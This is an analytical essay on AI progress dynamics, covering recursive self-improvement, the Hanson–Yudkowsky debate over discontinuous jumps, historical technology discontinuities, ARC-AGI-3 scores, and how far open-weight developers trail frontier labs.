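Eth and Davidson consider a future in which AI can do every research task, while the 9% estimate concerns AI that helps human researchers. The two cases are easier to compare by how much research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. With full automation, the same chips can run 1% more AI researchers, so effort rises by 1% and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. The 9% estimate implies a rise of only about 0.56% today (0.087 × 6.5). It is therefore quite possible that the loop is too weak for acceleration now but would be strong enough after full automation.

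The estimates behind Eth and Davidson's figure measure research effort mostly by counting the people working in a field, while *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers both the staff and the compute of leading companies. Suppose efficiency triples every year. If effort means the number of researchers in the field, and that grows by 50% a year, *r* is 2.7. If effort means the companies' staff and compute, and both triple every year, *r* is 1, which makes the same progress look much harder to achieve.

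The biggest disagreement is about compute. Eth and Davidson roughly halve their estimate of *r* to allow for fixed hardware, but no fixed discount is enough if labour and experiments are strong complements. Each additional AI researcher would then contribute less than the last, and the loop would stall even if it started out strong.

Full automation is also a strong assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of required tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. More efficient AI provides more labour for the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share that only humans can do. Gains in efficiency alone would leave the human tasks as a bottleneck. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't settle that part of the dispute.

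An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Repeatedly halving the cost of that process lowers the total from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and 56.3, but never below 50. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a growth spurt and considers it likely, because AI is better at some parts of research than others. Growth spurts are most likely in tasks where a program can quickly check the result, such as making existing code run faster. AI could become very good at these tasks without finding a better network design or becoming much more useful outside software and mathematics.

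## Whether progress comes in jumps

Feedback between AI and AI research could make progress very fast even if every step were small. A jump, by contrast, is a single advance that far exceeds the earlier trend. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely jumps are in AI.

### The two cases

Hanson starts from research on innovation in general, which finds that most of the value usually comes from small advances. He thinks computer science and AI have followed the same pattern so far. He accepts some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, but thinks anyone who expects AI to be another needs a specific reason.

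In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he gave the example of railways. A graph of the best locomotive's performance at each date since about 1800 has some jumps, but the biggest make up only a small part of the total improvement. One reason he gave is that a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works well, which spreads its benefit over time.

Hanson also thinks broad systems improve more smoothly than narrow ones. He argues that one secret invention can transform a product, but a nation makes so many products that no single invention changes its growth much. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software with near-human ability at almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy. He therefore expects it to improve as a nation does, while a program that plays one game is more like a single product.

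Yudkowsky thinks intelligence may be an exception, because a few insights could improve performance at nearly everything. His main example is human evolution, which made humans far more capable than chimpanzees even though the two species share about 95% of their DNA. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 passage in which he takes this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear.

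AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* questions whether human evolution is evidence that AI will progress in a jump. Evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, so the sudden appearance of those skills doesn't show that they are hard to approach gradually. AI developers do aim for useful skills, and would probably build somewhat worse versions of a humanlike system first. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

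### AlphaGo Zero

The dispute revived in October 2017, when Google's AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol after studying human games and then playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and improved by repeating four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
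2. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game.

The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, so the program always has a slightly better teacher.

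According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. It played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Training took far more hardware. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At an average of 211 moves per game, that is about 4,000 moves a second. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, written by an outsider, estimates that this took about 6,380 TPUs, which would have cost about $3 million to rent. On a single four-TPU machine, the same games would have taken about 13 years.

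AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* puts the cost of computing at roughly $10 million, including earlier experiments. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* finds a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between those two systems. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate with Hanson. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. It was also simpler than its predecessors, with one network instead of two and no handcrafted features. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI improving itself. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, the need for accumulated knowledge and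 specialised components should have prevented such rapid progress.

The amount of compute weakens the argument from speed. Training took only three days because thousands of chips worked at once. Yudkowsky himself noted that rivals might be unable to copy the program because they lacked TPUs or DeepMind's expertise. The argument from simplicity is stronger, because compute alone doesn't explain why the program didn't need human games.

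### How much one event can show

Hanson replied that one large advance is little evidence of how large AI advances usually are, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen. He added that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

This example uses invented numbers to show when the reply works. Suppose advances as large as AlphaGo Zero arrive at random, on average once every 20 years on Hanson's view and once every 5 years on Yudkowsky's. The table gives the chance of seeing such advances in a five-year period.

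| Large advances in five years | Chance on Hanson's view | Chance on Yudkowsky's view | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 22% | 63% | 2.9 |
| At least two | 2.6% | 26% | 10 |

Someone who started out undecided should give Yudkowsky's view a probability of 74% after one advance and 91% after two. A single event can therefore be strong evidence if the two views predict very different rates. But Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo, although a large advance, was consistent with the previous 70 years of computing. If he expected such advances about as often as Yudkowsky did, AlphaGo Zero isn't evidence for one view over the other.

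Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of the program that reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. AlphaZero extended the same invention, so it is not an independent second case, but it shows that the method was more general than a Go program needed to be. All three games, however, have exact rules and no hidden information, so a program can generate as much practice as it needs. AI Impacts also notes that it is unclear how hard anyone had previously tried to build one system that could play several games.

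Hanson also replied that programmers have long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected AGI to do the same.

Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. A single kind of network now writes code, translates and solves maths problems, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation of a simple, general method better than Hanson's expectation of a collection of tools. Yudkowsky has said that even he was surprised by how little architectural complexity this took. But the models became good at these tasks over years, as budgets grew and methods changed, which is closer to the pace Hanson expected.

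### The citation test

Hanson proposed a test that uses citations across the field rather than a single example. Bigger advances should attract more citations, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, its most-cited papers should have an unusually large share of the field's citations. He predicted that their share would not be unusually large.

He based this on a finding that citations follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines, once researchers divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. The curve is approximately lognormal, so the logarithms of the counts roughly form a bell curve. If that bell curve had a standard deviation of 1.1, for example, the top 1% of papers would receive about 11% of all citations and the top 10% about 43%.

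In 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that citations are equally lumpy in every field, and not very lumpy in any. This fits his prediction, but he described it as a general feature of academia. Comparing recent machine learning with other fields would test the prediction more directly.

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. If every field has the same curve, progress may be equally lumpy everywhere, or people's citing habits may produce that curve however large the advances are. Hanson considered the possibility that a paper's citations depend only on its rank within its field, in which case the curve would look the same whether the best paper is twice or a hundred times as important as the next. He thought this unlikely and wanted to see evidence for it.

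Some papers also attract more citations because they are already well known. A paper lists each source only once, whether it mentions the work in passing or depends on it completely. The Transformer's share of citations therefore can't measure how much it improved language-model training. Citation counts also exclude any advance that a company keeps secret.

Hanson has also suggested comparing the value of patents, and has asked for a dataset of software innovations that records how much each one contributed. A reader of Hanson's post offered an example from Arimaa, a board game. Over one year, changes to the winning program added about 400 Elo points. A couple of changes gained about 80 points each, together about 40% of the improvement, while a few gained 25 to 35 and many gained less. Like the records for Stockfish and the NanoGPT speedrun, this example covers only one narrow program,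 and Hanson's question is about broad ones.

### Small parts that work only together

Even if Hanson is right about the size of inventions, performance can still jump. A comment under Hanson's post gives the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements went into it, and none alone produced a working bomb. Together, they took the largest nuclear explosion from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT.

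Whether progress comes in jumps depends on how the parts contribute to performance. The table shows an imaginary machine with five parts, invented one at a time, that scores 100 when it has them all.

| Parts in place | Each part adds 20 points | Each missing part halves the score | Every part is essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 13 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 25 | 0 |
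| 4 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The five inventions could be equally difficult in all three columns, but only the last column has a sudden jump.

Current language models seem closer to the middle column, since no single component tested by Gundlach and colleagues even halved the compute needed. But those tests changed a design that already worked, so they can't show what would happen if someone found the last missing part of a design that doesn't work yet.

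*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that most technologies work somewhat even with a few parts missing. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows and improved through many separate inventions. The paper describes two kinds of exception. The first is something like a nuclear chain reaction, which can't happen until everything is in place. The second is something like the aeroplane, which appeared suddenly partly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. AI as a whole now gets so much investment that the second exception clearly doesn't apply to it.

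Scarce materials also made the bomb more sudden, though they don't fully explain its suddenness. Inventors usually build a crude device first to check that the principle works, but the bomb's designers had too little uranium and plutonium to do much of this, according to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. AI researchers can usually test a crude version of a method cheaply on a small model, but they have less opportunity to do so if the method works only at a very large scale.

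### A search for jumps in history

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology to find out how common jumps are. The researchers found candidates through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions. Discover reports that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. Because they looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, their results are closer to an upper limit than to an average for all technology.

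AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention raises it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only 5 years have passed, so this is a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted any jump of more than 10 years and called it large if it was at least 100. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

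The researchers found 88 jumps of more than 10 years, spread over 20 of the 38 trends. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust, and ten events caused all 14. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes these events and their possible causes, and the table shows six of the events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
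| The ship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 | An ambitious engineer wanted a giant ship |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the ocean | 351 | Aeroplanes at last had enough range |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 | New physics and a huge investment |
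| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 | A new class of materials |

On average, large robust jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. Even in this sample, most progress came in other ways, which supports Hanson. But among the 12 trends with at least one such jump, the share was 38%. Grace concluded that large jumps were still uncommon, but more common than she had previously thought.

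Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump equal to more than 10 years of progress at the earlier rate. The image-recognition result is weak evidence because it compares AlexNet with only two years of earlier competition results.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on how researchers extend the earlier trend. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. An AI result could likewise look like a jump when compared with one trend but not when compared with a faster one.

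The choice of measure matters even more. The 16 trends that concerned features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Designers can often push one feature to an extreme by giving up others. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried little explosive. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in how much explosive power a given amount of money could buy.

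Some jumps in one measure appear when steady progress in another passes a threshold. The first aeroplanes, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles an hour, similar to the fastest ocean liners, but couldn't cross the Atlantic. Their speed and range improved over the next 16 years, and by the time they could cross in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped even though aeroplanes had improved gradually. Someone following their range and speed could probably have predicted the jump.

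### Poor first versions

A big new idea can also have little immediate effect. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* finds that first versions are almost always poor. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save its first patient. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, so the jump in the table exists only for shorter ones.

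Large benefits from a new technology often come later, as people improve it. The maximum brightness of artificial light doubled about every 10 years between 1800 and 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. In the AI Impacts study, the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick observation, but a jump may be a sign of more fast progress to come.

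The Transformer is a partial example from AI, because developers got much of its benefit only later, as their budgets grew.

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* draws its patterns mostly from cases that people had already suggested as possible jumps, and it puts the chance that at least one pattern is mostly wrong at about 50%. The patterns also don't rule out a dangerous first version of a technology. The first nuclear weapon was useful immediately because a government spent heavily and needed a practical weapon, and the same could happen with a large AI project.

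### Christiano's argument from competition

Christiano thinks these weak early versions will make AI progress fairly continuous. He expects very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI, probably years before. A new technology usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. If the field is valuable, people notice the new technology and invest in it well before it catches up. Outsiders can then track its improvement and estimate when it will overtake the old one.

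Competition also removes easy improvements, because if a modest amount of work could produce a huge gain, someone in a crowded field would probably have done it already. AI Impacts makes a related point with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well history supports this theory, though nuclear weapons seem to fit it.

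The argument depends on what counts as a crowded field. In 1903, many people were interested in flight, including balloons and airships, but few were building aeroplanes. Likewise, AI research is crowded, but only a handful of researchers may be working on a particular approach. Christiano also accepts that he could be wrong. He has put a probability of about 30% on world output doubling in a single year without first doubling over four years, and 10% to 20% on something as abrupt as Yudkowsky imagines.

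### Byrnes's argument for a different kind of AI

In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, Byrnes argues that a neglected approach could appear abruptly. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything, to come from a kind of AI that learns more as a human brain does, rather than from language models. He takes the brain as evidence that a fairly simple and very general learning method exists, since people with much the same brains as their distant ancestors learned to do physics and fly to the moon.

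Byrnes expects a sudden rise because the kind of system he has in mind would not learn mainly by imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, so even a mediocre one can produce something useful. A system that has to work everything out for itself might achieve little until its learning method was nearly right, and by then it would need little further work to overtake humans. Byrnes guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. He also expects superintelligence to need surprisingly little compute.

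Smooth scaling laws and steady benchmark trends can't rule out a jump from a new method, because they describe the methods developers use now. AlphaGo Zero is a modest precedent, since it learned without human games and went from random moves to superhuman play in days. But it came after years of work on Go programs, used thousands of chips and could practise in a perfect simulation, which most real work doesn't offer.

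The brain shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but researchers may not find all of its important parts at once. If the learner's performance depends on those parts as in the middle column of the earlier table, a half-finished version would already do something impressive and attract competitors. Better language models also raise the standard that a new kind of AI has to beat. Byrnes's scenario therefore requires both that partial versions are nearly useless and that the finished version is much better than the language models available by then.

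### A sharp rise on one test

In 2026, AI systems improved very quickly on one prominent test, while their overall capability rose at about its usual pace. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March, according to the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The foundation's later reports, *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), give scores of 30.2% and 62.7%.

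Over the same months, the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its earlier trend, which predicts a gain of about 6 points for that period. Part of the contrast comes from reporting scores as percentages, so the table converts each score into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Date in 2026 | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 24 July | 30.2% | 0.43 |
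| 3 September | 62.7% | 1.68 |

The score rose by 30 points in about four months and then by 32 points in only six weeks, but the odds roughly tripled every month in both periods. Other test scores follow the same S-curve. Three results are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a jump between July and September.

The S-curve doesn't explain why the odds grew so quickly. Models may have gained a skill that matters a great deal in these games, such as testing a guess about the rules and remembering the result. Developers also had a strong reason to work on a famous test that their models were failing. The software around the model mattered too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software for fair comparisons, but 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

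When one skill improves, a broad index changes much less than a test of that skill. In a simple average of 38 tests, a 62-point rise on one of them adds only 1.6 points. The Epoch index also combines many tests, though not as a simple average. AI Impacts found a similar contrast in older technologies, where individual features jumped more often than overall performance. Its method can't be used to measure the size of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, because the test was too new to have an earlier trend for comparison.

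The choice of test also makes such rises look more common than they are. Researchers designed ARC-AGI-3 around tasks that AI systems found very hard, so scores started near zero and had a lot of room to rise. People then pay most attention to whichever test's scores are changing fastest.

The index, by contrast, can hide a change that matters. Suppose the only skill AI still lacks for many jobs is learning unfamiliar software by trying it out. A breakthrough in that skill might barely move the index, yet AI could suddenly do all of those jobs.

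## Small groups and large ones

An advance can come suddenly without leaving its inventors far ahead. For a group to get far ahead, somebody has to think of the advance, somebody has to make it work in a large model, and rivals have to fail to catch up. Different people may do the first two, and a group that is good at one may be poor at the other.

### Small teams and disruptive papers

The best-known evidence on who has new ideas comes from citations. *In search of innovative potential* (2024) traces the method to an index that Funk and Owen-Smith devised for patents. Wu, Wang and Evans adapted it to scientific papers in 2019. It depends on what later papers cite:

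disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that later researchers treat the paper as a fresh start, and −1 means that they always cite it together with the work it built on. If 10 later papers cite only the paper, 5 cite both and 5 cite only its references, the score is 0.25.

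Wu, Wang and Evans found that small teams were more likely than large ones to write disruptive papers, according to *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* (2026). The research database *SciSciNet* shows the same pattern across 48.6 million publications. As teams got larger, their papers became less disruptive but gathered more citations.

The index may partly measure citing habits, because a paper with a long reference list gives later authors more sources to cite alongside it, which lowers its score however original it is. *Disruption in Wrist Literature*, a study of one narrow medical field, found that the ten most disruptive papers had 1.8 authors on average, compared with 3.5 for all papers. But average scores were highest in the 1950s and 1960s, so if teams were also smaller then, the papers' age may explain some of the difference. The average score in that field was close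 to zero at every team size.

Small teams may well have more than their share of unusual ideas. But the citation studies don't show whether those teams worked independently or inside a large organisation that paid for their experiments, which matters a great deal in AI.

### The Transformer and DeepSeek's R1

Two well-documented cases, the Transformer and R1, show how different the origins of an advance can be. The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the Transformer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1.

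| | Transformer | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors on the paper | 8 | About 200 |
| Host | Google | A company funded by a Chinese hedge fund |
| Training compute (FLOP) | About 2 × 10¹⁹ | About 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Main borrowed ideas | Attention, shortcuts between layers | Transformer, mixture of experts, long chains of reasoning |
| Main new ideas | A network built on attention alone | Cheaper attention, simpler reinforcement learning |

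The Transformer's inventors needed little compute. They trained their larger translation model in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Other researchers had already added attention to translation networks in 2014. The new step was to remove the part that read text one word at a time, so that the network could process a whole passage at once. A different organisation, OpenAI, then did much of the work of scaling up the published design in its GPT models.

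R1 took nearly 200,000 times as much compute, and far more people. That was still little compute by the standards of its rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes a speculative guess that o1 took ten times as much as R1. DeepSeek's own inventions helped keep R1's compute low. One, called multi-head latent attention, compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, so it needs less memory while generating an answer.

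GRPO simplifies reinforcement learning by removing the need for a second large model, which developers had often trained to predict how well an attempt should do. The model being trained attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer scores 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below.

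Neither the Transformer nor DeepSeek's models came from a small group working alone. A few people designed the Transformer, but they worked for one of the richest companies in the world and used components that others had invented. DeepSeek had a smaller budget than its rivals, but it employed a large team and used an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. That list may favour rich companies, because an idea that helps only in large models doesn't become famous until someone has trained a large model with it.

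### What a large budget adds

A developer with more compute often gets more out of the same idea. In the earlier example of two imaginary methods, suppose one developer has 1,000 units of compute, another has a million, and both switch to the new method. A rival still using the old method would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the larger developer as to match the smaller one, even though the larger developer has only 1,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers and concluded that progress in methods has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

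Large budgets also pay for more experiments. Suppose that one idea in 20 works at scale, and that only an expensive test can show which ones do. A company that can afford 100 tests has a 99% chance of finding at least one good idea, while a company that can afford 10 has a 40% chance. These numbers are invented, but a tenfold difference in budgets is realistic. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

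Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A follower has to work out which details matter, then train a new model for perhaps three months while the leaders continue to improve. Large companies can also copy small ones, especially when the small ones publish their models.

Poorer companies may be more willing to try new methods, because a failure costs less in a small training run, and they have more reason to save compute. But they also have to compete for staff, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore expects richer companies to find new methods at least as fast as poorer ones.

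### How much of a lead is secret

A company can be ahead because it has more compute or because it knows something that others don't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these two explanations using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They converted each model's MMLU-Pro score into log odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and estimated how these depended on training compute, release date and developer.

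Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The table shows what contributed to the rise in the top score from 30.2% (Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% (GPT-4.5).

| Contribution | Change in log odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Everything specific to the model | −1.3 |
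| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

On this account, compute alone explains more than 100% of the rise, and secret methods contributed little. Secret methods mattered much more for small models. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. Over the same period, the compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold. Shared and company-specific improvements contributed about equally to that drop.

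The result for the frontier is less secure than it looks because it relies partly on estimates of compute. Companies rarely disclose the compute behind closed models, so Mertens and colleagues took some of their figures from one website's estimates. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later and very large model. If the GPT-4.5 figure is too high, the analysis attributes too much of the gain to compute and has to subtract something elsewhere, which could explain the −1.3. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates and still found that compute mattered most, but this removed many of the most important models.

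The estimates for the leading companies are also very imprecise. OpenAI's figures imply that it uses compute about 10 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, but the margin of error runs from less than 1 to several hundred times, so the data can't rule out a large secret advantage at the frontier.

For small models, part of the advantage may come from distillation, because the study doesn't count the teacher model's compute. It also leaves out reasoning models, whose developers have changed their methods a great deal since 2024.

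### A fixed budget against a growing one

Even if compute determines who leads, diminishing returns might make the lead matter less. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leading developer, whose spending grows every year, with a developer of "meek" models, whose budget stays fixed. Both developers benefit equally from cheaper chips and better methods.

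Suppose these shared improvements multiply what a dollar of training achieves by *g* each year, and the leader's spending also grows by a factor of *i*. Both start with effective compute *C₀*. If the reducible loss is A × C^(−α), the gap between them after *t* years is:

gap = A × C₀^(−α) × [g^(−αt) − (g × i)^(−αt)]

At the start, the two terms in the brackets are equal and the gap is zero. The leader's loss then falls faster, so the gap opens. Later, the leader has little reducible loss left to remove while the other developer still has plenty, so the gap closes again. It is widest when both losses are falling at the same rate:

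peak time = ln[ln(g × i) / ln(g)] / (α × ln(i))

The starting budget doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects the size of the gap but not when it peaks.

In an invented example, cheaper chips contribute a factor of 1.4 a year and better methods a factor of 3, so *g* is 4.2. The leader's budget triples every year and *α* is 0.154. With these values, the gap peaks after 3.4 years.

| Year | Leader's budget, as a multiple of the fixed one | Loss, fixed budget | Loss, leader | Gap | Years behind |
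|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 3.4 | 42 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 8.7 |

Losses here are reducible losses. By year 20, the leader spends billions of times as much as the developer with the fixed budget, but its loss is barely lower. The last column shows that developer falling about five months further behind each year, even as the gap in loss shrinks.

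With their own estimates, Gundlach and colleagues also get a peak after a little over three years, or about ten years with the shallower exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found. They expect people who only want to run a model to catch up much sooner. If running costs fall tenfold, the same budget can run a model ten times as large, which takes about 100 times the compute to train.

The results from real data were mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best model came much closer to the best overall after 2024. When models were grouped by size instead of price, the gap stayed constant or grew.

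The result depends on shared progress. Suppose that in the example above, the leader keeps every better method secret, so the other developer benefits only from cheaper chips. The gap then peaks after about six years instead of 3.4, and at its peak is three times as large. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* observed in 2023 that leading developers were becoming reluctant to publish their advances, leaving others to rely on leaks or independent discovery.

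### Where the gap stays open

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in another metric. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a 2026 follow-up by Alex Fogelson, the three original researchers and another colleague, shows that whether the gap closes depends on how it is measured.

The gap between the two developers eventually closes on any measure with a limit, such as test scores or loss, because both developers' effective compute keeps growing and brings them toward the same limit. The length of task a model can complete, or its horizon, has no such limit. If both developers' models start with a horizon of one hour and the horizon doubles whenever the reducible loss halves, the horizons in the example are 9 and 50 hours after ten years. After 20 years, they are 83 and about 2,450 hours, even though the two models are almost equal in loss.

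Not every measure without a ceiling behaves like this. The boundary is a measure proportional to log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. On such a scale, a model gains one point each time the number of zeros in its compute figure grows tenfold. Going from 10² to 10²⁰ adds one point, and gaining another requires 10²⁰⁰.

In the example, the leader's compute figure eventually has about 1.8 times as many zeros as the other developer's, so the gap on this scale settles at about a quarter of a point. The gap closes on any measure that grows more slowly than this, even one without a ceiling, but remains and may widen on a measure that grows faster. Common measures without a ceiling grow much faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, rises with the logarithm of compute, so a developer with a fixed budget would fall further behind on it every year.

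A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a better engine makes no difference to someone who only wants to beat people. But in a match between engines, the stronger one still wins. Some AI markets may resemble the engine match. If a customer gives the whole contract to the company with the best model, even a tiny lead is enough to win it.

For other uses, a model only has to be good enough. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of a model that can reliably help someone reproduce a known software vulnerability. Once the leader has such a model, less wealthy developers will probably build one too, and a large budget only determines how long they take. They could still take a long time, because the theory covers the distant future and the gap may widen for years first.

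### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a rough measure of how quickly others catch up. In Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, from May 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. They scored 8 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

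The lag in months depends on how it is measured. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The four-month figure comes from finding when a closed model first reached the same score, which can give a different result because closed models improve in uneven steps. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but by the week of Kimi's release GPT-5.5 was at 158.2.

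Other comparisons give longer lags:

- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, put the best open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier models.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks for a newer model, in October 2026.
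- The analysis *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap almost by a factor of two compared with private ones.

The private benchmarks matter because developers may train specifically for public tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite its good scores. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

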